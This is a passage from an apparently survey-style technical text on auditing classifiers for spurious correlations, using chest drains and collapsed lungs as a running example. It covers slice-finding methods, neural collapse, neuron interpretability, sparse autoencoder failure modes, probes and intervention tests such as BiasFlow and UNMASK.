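A method that identified the exceptional birds perfectly but returned all five groups in one mixed list would have a precision-at-10 of about 0.2 if the groups were equally common, because on average only two of the top ten images would belong to any one group. Failure Directions, an earlier method, scored 0.19. It has the same limitation because it draws a single boundary per class between likely errors and likely successes.

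FACTS separates the groups in a second stage. For each class, it fits a mixture of 36 slices by maximising

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(b_i\mid S_j)^{\alpha}$$

Here z is an image's CLIP embedding, and b contains the amplified network's logits, its class scores before they are turned into probabilities. The exponent α sets how much weight the logits get. The design resembles Domino's mixture model, but Domino clusters all classes together and uses a standard network's predicted label.

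Yenamandra and colleagues changed the inputs to the second stage one at a time on the 95% version.

| Inputs to the clustering | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted label | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 0.38 |
| CLIP and predicted label | 0.38 |
| CLIP and a standard network's logits | 0.36 |
| Amplified logits | 0.58 |
| CLIP and amplified logits | 0.62 |

Most of the performance came from the amplified logits, and a standard network's logits added nothing to CLIP. The dataset's design probably helps explain this. Each setting is linked to a different class, so a network that follows settings gives a bird in water a high score for boats and a bird on rock a high score for mammals. Its six logits are therefore nearly enough to identify the setting. With two classes, the logits could indicate only whether an image looked like an exception. The predicted label is much less informative than the logits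 because the amplified network still classifies many exceptions correctly. For example, it may label a bird in water "bird" but score "boat" almost as high.

The ablation shows that the prediction can contain a lot of information about the correlate once training makes the network follow it. It does not show that the exceptions form clusters in a hidden layer, because these logits are outputs.

The comparison with other methods depends strongly on the dataset.

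| Precision-at-10 | Failure Directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++, 95% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

*GH-ESD* (2025) includes a later comparison in which a related method, ViG-FACTS, scores 0.65 on the 95% version, so the score has risen only slightly since.

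The task would be harder on audit data with few exceptions. The NICO++ test set has 50 images of every combination, so five-sixths of the images are exceptions, and ten random images of the right class would score 0.17. The validation set, on which FACTS fits its slices, follows the correlation, and we calculate that its 1,979 images include only about three from each exception group. FACTS can evidently learn something useful from so few, but an auditor without a test set with more exceptions could not fill a list of ten with images from one exception group.

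### The amplified network is not the audited one

Suppose two hospitals train classifiers on the same X-rays, and only the first classifier relies on drains. Amplification uses only the X-rays and their labels, so it would return the same patients without drains for both classifiers. It shows which shortcut the training data make easy to learn, but not whether a particular classifier took it.

Yenamandra and colleagues' own heat maps show that the two networks can differ. On some exceptions that the standard network classified correctly, it focused on features of the object, while the amplified network focused on the setting and predicted the class linked to it. An auditor who assumed that the standard network made the same mistakes as the amplified one would have been wrong about these images.

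In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) point out that amplified networks can also memorise exceptions, often within a few passes through the data. They therefore train an image generator on the biased dataset and use it to produce new images of each class. If at least 95% of the real images follow the correlation, the generated ones should follow it almost entirely. They then train a network only on the generated images, so it can't memorise the real exceptions. When they run this network on the real training images, they mark as exceptions the ones it misclassifies with unusually high loss. This avoids the memorisation problem, but because the network was not trained on any real images, it is further removed from the audited model than the networks in earlier work on amplification.

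Amplification also assumes that the easiest feature to learn is the spurious one. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with coloured digits. XRM trains networks to rely increasingly on easy features, uses their mistakes to divide the data into groups, and then trains a new classifier to do well on every group. When shape was the genuine feature and colour the spurious one, accuracy rose from 37% to 71%. When colour was the genuine feature, accuracy fell from 85% to 57%. As in Lin and colleagues' examples, the combined training data look the same in both versions.

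One remedy is to suggest possible correlates and test them in separate steps. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) draws candidate groupings from several networks' representations of the same images, then tests each candidate in the activations of the model that needs correcting. An amplified network could also supply candidates. The auditor would then check whether the audited model does worse on the suggested slice, and whether changing the correlate changes its predictions.

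An auditor may not be able to amplify correlations. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* assumes that an outside party usually has only the finished model and some held-out images, not the original training pipeline. FACTS needs the training data or something very similar, so it is better suited to developers checking their own models than to outside auditors.

### Neural collapse

Memorisation concerns predictions, but long training can also change the arrangement of the activations. In a phenomenon called neural collapse, the last-layer activations of all the training images in a class converge towards a single point after the network has stopped making training errors. The usual measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between them:

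$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

K is the number of classes, Σ_W describes the variation of activations around their class average, and Σ_B describes the variation among the class averages. The dagger marks a form of matrix inverse. A value of zero means complete collapse. Images of collapsed lungs would then have identical activations with or without a drain, and no slice finder or probe could separate the two groups.

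Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether subgroups within a class remain distinguishable after collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. A ResNet-18 trained on the five merged labels showed the usual signs of collapse, but the small remaining variation still separated the original classes. They made a two-dimensional map of each merged class and split it into two clusters with k-means. They then trained a new last layer with the clusters as labels. It recognised the original ten classes in test images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The separation was still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

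The result has limits that matter for spurious correlations. The merged classes were equally large and very different from each other, and the researchers knew there were two. When they used natural groupings instead, the activations of bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, as did those of crabs and lobsters. X-rays of collapsed lungs with and without a drain may be more like these pairs than like aeroplanes and dogs. The separation appeared in ResNet and DenseNet models but not in VGG, an older design.

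Exceptions can prevent collapse. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, followed a network for 500 passes through a version of CIFAR-10 in which 5% of the images broke a planted correlation. For about the first 60 passes, the network learned the correlate and its activations moved quickly towards collapse. It then began to fit the exceptions, and the collapse stalled. The training loss on exceptions eventually reached zero, but accuracy on new ones remained low.

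Collapse may not arise at all in the usual benchmarks. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured it on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. They expected to find it because it would have explained why networks become biased, but they found no strong evidence of it, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The spread of activations was also similar for training and held-out data, within a factor of ten. For images, they used the 100,352 activations that ResNet-50 averages to produce the 2,048 in its last hidden layer, so the averaged activations could be somewhat more collapsed.

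Collapse is therefore a weaker reason than memorisation to distrust training activations, but it can still mislead. *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification* (2024) describes how wrong labels in one patient group can make the groups' activations converge to the same points on the training data while test performance drops.

### Training data or held-out data

Held-out data avoid most of these problems. The network can't have memorised images it never saw, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that collapse on the training set does not carry over to test images. But held-out sets are usually smaller, so they contain fewer exceptions.

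Setting aside 20% of the Waterbirds training images would give an auditor about 11 waterbirds on land and 211 on water. If Kumar's original network were as accurate on each group as it was on the test set, it would misclassify about 18 of these birds, only five of them on land.

XRM, a method from Pezeshki and colleagues, trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. Each network then classifies the half it did not see. This gives a held-out prediction for every training image, so all 56 waterbirds on land become usable. To amplify the correlation, XRM also changes some training labels to match the held-out predictions. With two classes, the probability of a change is 2p − 1, where p is the confidence of the held-out prediction, so a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time. On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels belonged to exceptions.

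A robust classifier trained on the resulting groups reached 87% worst-group accuracy, the same as with human group labels. A method based on training errors reached 79% if the researchers stopped the first network at exactly the right moment, and 68% if they did not. Held-out predictions avoid that timing choice, which normally requires group labels. But the predictions come from two new networks, so they have the same weakness when used as evidence about the audited network.

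The proportion of exceptions in held-out data can matter more than whether the data are new, and collecting more data from the same source would not change that proportion. Hill and colleagues retrained only the last layer of biased networks on held-out data and varied the ratio of exceptions to typical examples. Retraining clearly helped only when this ratio was higher than in the original training set. They studied repair, but rare exceptions cause a similar difficulty in an audit.

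Researchers can make a method look better than it is by testing it on data with many exceptions to the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, Domino's precision-at-10 was 1.0 in Yenamandra and colleagues' experiment but 0.53 in Konforti and colleagues' experiment. Konforti and colleagues avoided the official validation set because its backgrounds are not correlated with the type of bird. The experiments also differ in other ways, but the lower figure is probably closer to what an auditor should expect from data that share the training set's correlation.

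## Auditing with neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A slice finder starts from a model's mistakes, and there are few of these when the audit data contain few exceptions to the spurious correlation. An auditor can instead examine what each of the model's internal units detects. If a unit responds to chest drains and raises the score for a collapsed lung, the auditor has reason to suspect that the model relies on drains, even if the audit data include no untreated patients.

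These units are called learned features. The simplest is a neuron, one of the numbers in a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a latent is an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. In each case, the auditor looks at the images that activate the unit most and tries to name what they share. The auditor then works out how far the unit moves the prediction and judges whether the unit is relevant to the task.

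### How much one neuron contributes

A neuron's effect on the prediction is easy to calculate in the last hidden layer, because neuron k adds exactly w_k times its activation to the score w·Z + b. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.8 and an activation of 2 on X-rays with a drain and 0 on the rest. A drain then adds 1.6 to the score, which is enough to raise the predicted probability of a collapsed lung from 31% to 69%.

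This calculation doesn't show what made the neuron fire. The neuron may respond to something that usually accompanies a drain, such as surgical tape, and finding out would require changing the image.

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer, too many to inspect one by one. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) reduces the work by giving classifiers a last layer that uses only a few activations. Annotators then described the patterns they saw in classifiers trained on ImageNet, most often colour and shape. The auditor still has to know what the label means, because colour may be a fair cue for a lemon but a misleading one for a car.

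### Why the strongest images can hide the cue

Auditors usually label a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, show how this can fail. They trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training images, the position matched the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

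They then ranked images by the network's output for "square". The top six were all large squares, and nothing about them suggested that position mattered. But of six random images from around the point where the output crosses zero, three were non-squares on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere.

The two-variable model of lungs and drains helps explain this. When both features act along one direction, their effects roughly cancel in the exceptions, so the exceptions' scores centre near zero. If the classes are equally large and 5% of each are exceptions, about 17% of the images scoring near zero are exceptions, compared with less than 1% of those scoring near 3. An auditor who looked only at the highest-scoring images would see collapsed lungs with drains and could not tell which of the two mattered.

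O'Mahony and colleagues ranked images by output neurons, so an auditor could find the same images from the predictions alone. Their method for real data, applied to CelebA and Waterbirds, also uses the hidden layer. It selects images with outputs near zero, clusters their last-layer activations to find images that break the correlation, and retrains the last layer on those images.

A cue that shows up in the middle of the range isn't necessarily harmful. Networks trained with a weak link between shape and position did slightly better on test images without the link than a network trained with no link. Accuracy fell only when the link in training was strong.

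### How interpretable single neurons are

Inspecting neurons makes sense only if each one has a meaning that a person can state. For years, many researchers doubted that neurons have such meanings, partly because a well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

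*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99–100% of them were after some improvements to the model's design that left its size and training data unchanged. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the Stanford researcher Chris Potts described it as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

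Other work on language models has reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

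Even when neurons are interpretable, there can be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or part of one) to keep their loss within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, although it fell as a share of each model's neurons. An image classifier with 2,048 neurons in its last layer is much more manageable.

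A neuron that responds to one clear concept can still mislead an auditor. The car-and-cat neuron turned out to respond to a V shape that cars and cats share, according to the same press summary, so someone who named it from its top images would have named the wrong thing. Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller networks cover broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. By that standard, a neuron that fires on collapsed lungs with drains would count as clear, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether the collapsed lung or the drain makes it fire.

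The usual tests of a neuron's description may not catch this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge model descriptions of neurons from another Qwen model. The judge could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. A similar test on X-rays would be too easy. If nearly all collapsed lungs have drains, the description "collapsed lung" would separate the images that most activate a drain neuron from random ones almost as well as "drain" would. A useful test has to include images that show a collapsed lung or a drain, but not both.

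Tigges and colleagues also found that their model depends most on strong activations, and that descriptions fit those best. This is compatible with O'Mahony and colleagues' advice to look at the middle of the range, because an auditor looking for a spurious correlation needs both. Strong activations can show what a hidden neuron mainly detects, and outputs near zero show where two cues disagree.

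Shone and Dunlap tested practical uses of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Those behaviours were built in deliberately, so they may be easier to isolate than a correlation a network learned alongside the real task.

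### Finding suspicious directions in biased classifiers

In biased image classifiers, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* ranks the concepts it has extracted without using labels for the correlate. For each misclassified image, it moves the activations a short way in the direction that lowers the loss L fastest:

$$z' = z - d\,\nabla_z L$$

Here d is the size of the step. The method then checks which concepts the step has switched on or off. If the model misses a waterbird on land, the bird is already present in the activations, so the step should mainly switch on the missing water. If the model mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the step should switch the water off. A concept's score is the average of the share of missed images on which it switches on and the share of false alarms on which it switches off. Each share is reduced by the share of those images on which the concept changes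 the other way.

On Waterbirds, about four concepts per model scored above the chosen threshold of 0.55. In the image patches that most activated these concepts, background made up more than 80% of the pixels on average. On coloured digits, networks trained without a link between colour and label produced no colour direction. This check is useful because a method that found a colour direction in every network would not help an auditor identify the biased ones. However, the study reports only that no concept in the unbiased networks scored above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.55 could still produce false alarms.

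The method could also mistake a genuine feature for a spurious one. With two classes and a linear last layer, the gradient is

$$\nabla_z L = (p-y)\,w$$

where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, written as 1 or 0. It therefore points along the same line w for every image, and a concept scores highly if w gives it a large weight and it tends to be absent from the missed images. That is true of a drain. But a model may also miss some collapsed lungs because the collapse is small, and the lung concept would then be weak or absent too. The step could switch it on, so the method would flag the feature that the task is about.

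Suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 points on CelebA, which is evidence that the models used them. The CelebA concepts matched gender poorly, so a direction can evidently matter for a model's errors without corresponding to the attribute that researchers labeled.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder learns its own set of directions. It takes the activations z for one input and computes a long list of latents f, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction d_j for each active latent:

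$$f=\sigma\big(E(z-\mu)+e\big),\qquad \hat z=\mu+\sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

E, e, μ and the directions d_j are learned, and σ sets negative values to zero. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes latents towards zero. A newer version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input. L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

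The hope is that each latent corresponds to one concept. When an auditor applies the method to a classifier's last hidden layer, the score splits into contributions:

$$w\cdot z+b=(w\cdot\mu+b)+\sum_j f_j\,(w\cdot d_j)+w\cdot(z-\hat z)$$

If a latent for drains has a large positive w·d_j, drains raise the score. The last term is the part of the score that comes from what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. An auditor should check the size of this term, because a correlate missing from the dictionary can still affect the prediction through it.

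Neither term of the training objective includes the label, the classifier's prediction or human concepts. Training favors short descriptions of the activations, and the shortest description may represent two things that usually occur together as one feature.

### How sparsity can merge a drain with a collapsed lung

Suppose a collapsed lung adds one unit to the activations along a direction u, and a drain adds one unit along a direction v at right angles to u. The data contain 1,900 collapsed lungs with a drain, 100 collapsed lungs without one, and 100 healthy lungs with a drain. Healthy lungs without a drain add nothing along either direction, so they don't affect the comparison. The autoencoder has two latents.

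The obvious dictionary has one latent for collapsed lungs and one for drains. If only one latent can be active per image, the autoencoder can reproduce the collapse or the drain in each of the 1,900 images of treated patients, but not both. Each of these images has a squared error of 1, for a total of 1,900.

If we replace the drain latent with one that points halfway between the two directions, (u + v)/√2, this merged latent reproduces the activations of all 1,900 treated patients exactly, and the other latent still reproduces those of the 100 untreated ones. Errors remain only for the 100 healthy patients with a drain. The autoencoder minimizes these errors by activating the merged latent weakly, which leaves an error of ½ per image, or 50 in total.

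| Latents | Total error, one active | Total error, up to two active |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung; drain | 1,900 | 0 |
| Collapsed lung with drain; collapsed lung | 50 | 50 |

With up to two latents active, the separate dictionary is better because it makes no errors. The merged dictionary still can't represent a drain without a collapsed lung. It would have to subtract the latent for a collapsed lung from the latent for a collapsed lung with a drain, and latent activations can't be negative.

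Merging can reduce the error even when exceptions are more common than this. The ChestX-ray14 test set has 1,692 collapsed lungs with a drain, 973 without one and 10,494 drains without a collapsed lung. If only one latent can be active at a time, a dictionary with separate latents for collapsed lungs and drains would have an error of 1,692. A dictionary with a merged latent and one for drains would have an error of 487, half the number of collapsed lungs without a drain. In this example, some form of merging reduces the error unless each group of exceptions is more than twice as large as the group with both features.

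The penalty in the basic version also favours merging, because describing a treated patient takes a total activation of 2 with two separate latents but only √2 (about 1.41) with the merged latent.

A merged latent could easily mislead an auditor. The images that activate it most strongly would all show collapsed lungs, so a radiologist might well name it "collapsed lung" and approve of a model that relies on it. Measuring the latent's contribution to the model's output wouldn't expose the mistake, because the contribution is the same whether the model gives the lung direction a weight of 1 and the drain direction 0, or the reverse. The other latent would reveal the difference, but it is fully active on only 100 images, and an auditor might not look at it.

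If there were no exceptions, one merged latent would reproduce everything, and a higher L0 wouldn't help. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the same point in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* about two features that always occur together. They compare an autoencoder to someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a single word for the pair, which becomes inconvenient only when a tree appears alone.

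Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about cases where each feature sometimes occurs without the other. They prove that, under certain conditions and with a suitable L0, larger dictionaries recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. A bigger dictionary may therefore help an auditor separate drains from collapsed lungs, if the data include enough cases of one without the other.

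### Toy experiments with the wrong sparsity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied merging in synthetic data whose true features they knew. Their first experiment had five features, each with its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was present in 40% of the inputs, so an input contained two features on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were not correlated with one another.

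An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features perfectly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the autoencoder moved away from it. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no component of each other's features. When the correlations were negative, they gained a negative component of the first feature instead.

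The second pattern also matters for spurious correlations. If support devices mostly appear with healthy lungs, as in one of the planted failures described earlier, a latent for collapsed lungs could acquire a negative "device" component. This would not be obvious from the images that activate the latent most strongly, because they would just show collapsed lungs without devices.

A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations, about 11 of them present at a time. The autoencoder learned the correct features with an L0 of 11 and still learned many of them with an L0 of 18, but an L0 of 5 affected every latent.

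Mean squared error, the usual measure of quality, would not have exposed the problem. With an L0 of 5, the incorrect autoencoder had an error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum, so training moves away from it. Raising L0 later didn't fully repair the latents, but lowering it from too high a value still led to the correct features.

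They propose choosing L0 by training several autoencoders and comparing the directions of their latents. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs among the h latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i,d_j)\rvert$$

Merged latents share components, so they tend to point in similar directions. In the example above, the similarity is 0 for the separate pair and 0.71 for the merged pair. In the toy data, the average similarity was lowest at the correct L0.

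On two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the measure rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near that value. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that those autoencoders' latents probably mix correlated features.

They acknowledge that the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. In one Gemma layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. The measure is also an average over the whole dictionary. The autoencoders in these experiments had 32,768 latents, which make about 537 million pairs, so a single latent that merged drains with collapsed lungs would hardly change it.

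These results come from language models and from synthetic data in which all the feature directions were at right angles. A biased classifier may be a harder case, because a classifier trained to predict one label from both the lung and the drain may represent them along similar directions. If they shared a single direction, no choice of L0 would separate them.

### Chance findings and unstable latents

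An auditor who checks thousands of latents will find some that match the label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with a statistical method called knockoffs. For each latent, it generates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the label beyond them. It then trains a classifier on the real and fake latents together and calculates

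$$W_j=\lvert\beta_j\rvert-\lvert\tilde\beta_j\rvert$$

where the two terms are the sizes of the weights on the real latent and its fake. If a latent adds nothing to the others, W should be positive or negative equally often. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method chooses the lowest cut-off t for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{W_j\ge t\}}\le 0.1$$

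Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, for a connection with the sentiment of film reviews, and selected 129. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of these should be false discoveries on average. This guarantee is only approximate because the method compares real latents with fake ones drawn from a normal distribution, while real latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The experiment also used only one model and one random seed. A latent can miss the cut-off because its effect is weak, so the experiment doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal.

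For an audit, the bigger limitation is that spurious correlations aren't chance findings. Drains predict the label in the training data, so a latent for drains should pass the test. The test also uses only the latents and labels, so it can't show whether the model relies on a latent.

Retraining the autoencoder can also change its latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace much of this change in language models to a few activations with enormous values, which can put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many combinations of latents, and each training run learns a different one.

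Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's performance fell when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Other researchers have used such rankings to identify spurious features in classifiers, so an auditor who started at the top of the ranking could study latents that exist in only one run.

A sparse autoencoder can have a good reconstruction score and still miss information that an audit needs. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. If the trace of a spurious correlate is in the missed variation, the autoencoder's dictionary may not contain it.

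The proposed fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of recurring latents among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, penalizing the size of the latents also raised the share, from 6.4% to 94.9%.

In one language model, the dominant direction was much weaker in the final layer, and the problem disappeared there. The problem may therefore matter less in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, where removing the dominant direction could even do harm. A two-class classifier's activations may vary mostly along the direction that separates the classes, and a correlate merged with the prediction would lie along that direction too. Removing it would leave the autoencoder with little of the signal the auditor wants to find. Training two autoencoders and comparing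 their latents is a safer first check.

### Sparse autoencoders compared with probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built from latents with ordinary probes, which use activations directly, on 113 text classification tasks. The activations came from the language model Gemma-2-9B. To build a probe from latents, they picked the latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them.

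They tested whether adding the latent-based probes to five kinds of ordinary probe improved results when the best method for each task was chosen on validation data. The latent-based probes won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. The latent-based probes also had no advantage when there were few training examples, the classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

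In the test closest to a spurious correlation, ordinary probes generalised better than latent-based probes. The test used eight tasks in which the test text differed from the training text, for example because it was in another language. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected latents to help, since a probe built on meaningful concepts might ignore accidental patterns. An L0 that was too low may partly explain the result, as the latent-based probes generally improved with higher L0.

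Latents have the advantage that a person or another model can read their descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues used these descriptions to look for spurious latents in three probes that had done badly on the changed text. One probe was meant to detect the phrase "living room". Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the eight by relevance, and keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUC by 0.024. The gain was 0.052 on a second task, but the third seemed to need all eight latents.

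Reading the latents can expose an irrelevant cue, although removing the cue helped only a little. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to identify spurious correlations in datasets, but simple methods without an autoencoder gave similar results. The spurious cues in these experiments came from the data used to train the probes. The language model had not learned a planted shortcut, so the comparison may not carry over directly to a biased image classifier.

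The comparison also favours probes because every task came with labels for the concept. An auditor who has never thought of drains has no such labels, but can still get the idea by examining neurons and latents. The auditor can then label drains on a few hundred X-rays and check the idea directly.

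## Intervention tests: is the encoded correlate actually used?

An auditor who has found a latent or a direction for drains still doesn't know whether the classifier relies on drains. Networks also encode attributes that hardly affect their predictions, as Alloula and colleagues' digit network did. To test for reliance, the auditor has to change the attribute, keep everything else as constant as possible, and see whether the prediction changes.

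Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) show in *BiasFlow* that activations alone reveal little about whether a classifier uses what they encode. They trained a hair-colour classifier on CelebA with GroupDRO, which uses gender labels to keep the loss low in the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, but a probe could read gender from its activations with 92.5% accuracy. They then froze the network and trained a new last layer on the original, biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% for standard training. The two classifiers compute identical activations for every photograph, so no probe or clustering of those activations could show an auditor which one has the problem.

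### Changing the image or changing the activations

An auditor can change the attribute in the input. If x is an X-ray with a drain and x′ is the same X-ray with the drain erased, the test measures

$$\Delta_{\text{input}} = P(\hat Y=1\mid x') - P(\hat Y=1\mid x)$$

averaged over many images. This captures the drain's effect by every route through the network.

The auditor can instead leave the image alone and remove a feature from the activations. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents the drain, the test computes

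$$\tilde z = z-(z\cdot v)\,v, \qquad \Delta_{\text{act}} = P(\hat Y=1\mid \tilde z) - P(\hat Y=1\mid z)$$

This measures how much the prediction depends on one part of the activations, which the auditor assumes to represent the drain.

The two-variable model of lungs and drains shows how the results can differ. The table gives the predicted probability of a collapsed lung for a typical patient who has both a collapsed lung and a drain.

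| | Separate directions, drain used | Separate directions, drain ignored | One shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original X-ray | 84% | 67% | 84% |
| Drain erased from the X-ray | 43% | 67% | 44% |
| Drain direction removed from the activations | 67% | 67% | 50% |

Both tests distinguish between the two models that have separate directions for the lung and the drain. In the model that uses the drain, removing the drain direction has a smaller effect than erasing the drain from the image, because removal moves the activations only to the midpoint between "drain" and "no drain". If the lung and the drain share a direction, removing it gives every patient a probability of 50%, whatever the state of their lungs, but erasing the drain from the image still gives the right answer.

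### UNMASK: proposing and testing shortcuts in text

An auditor must suspect an attribute before they can edit it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate both finding suspect attributes and testing them for text classifiers. They prompt a language model to find recurring surface patterns in batches of training examples, shown without their labels. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text, such as whether two sentences share more than two words.

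After merging duplicates and repairing faulty code, they run the patterns on 5,000 training examples. They keep the patterns that are associated with a label in both one part of the sample and a held-out part, then select the ten best. This reduces 625 proposals to ten on MNLI, where the task is to say whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

So far the process has examined only the data. The next step checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. Finally, a language model makes the smallest edits that remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks whether the correct label is unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if removing it lowers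 the probability of the associated label by a statistically significant average of more than 3 percentage points.

By this test, the language model BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns, and RoBERTa, a related model with more pretraining, used six. The table shows five of the patterns. An odds ratio of 10 means the odds of the label are ten times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | Used by |
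|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There" or "is" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

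RoBERTa's predictions moved by less than 3 points for the patterns that only BERT used, which is fairly good evidence that two models trained on the same data can rely on different shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row to argue that a model does not necessarily use a strong link in the data, but this result is less clear. The test had only 27 usable examples and, by their own estimate, about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The average change was nearly as large as for negation, so BERT may well use this pattern too.

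On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, both models used all ten patterns. Six contained words for religious, racial or other identity groups, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by more than 40 points. The biggest fall, 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot". An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so the test can show that a model uses a cue, but not that the cue is spurious.

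These figures also overstate each pattern's effect, because several patterns often occur in one comment and the main test removes them together. When the edits removed only interjections, BERT's change was no longer significant.

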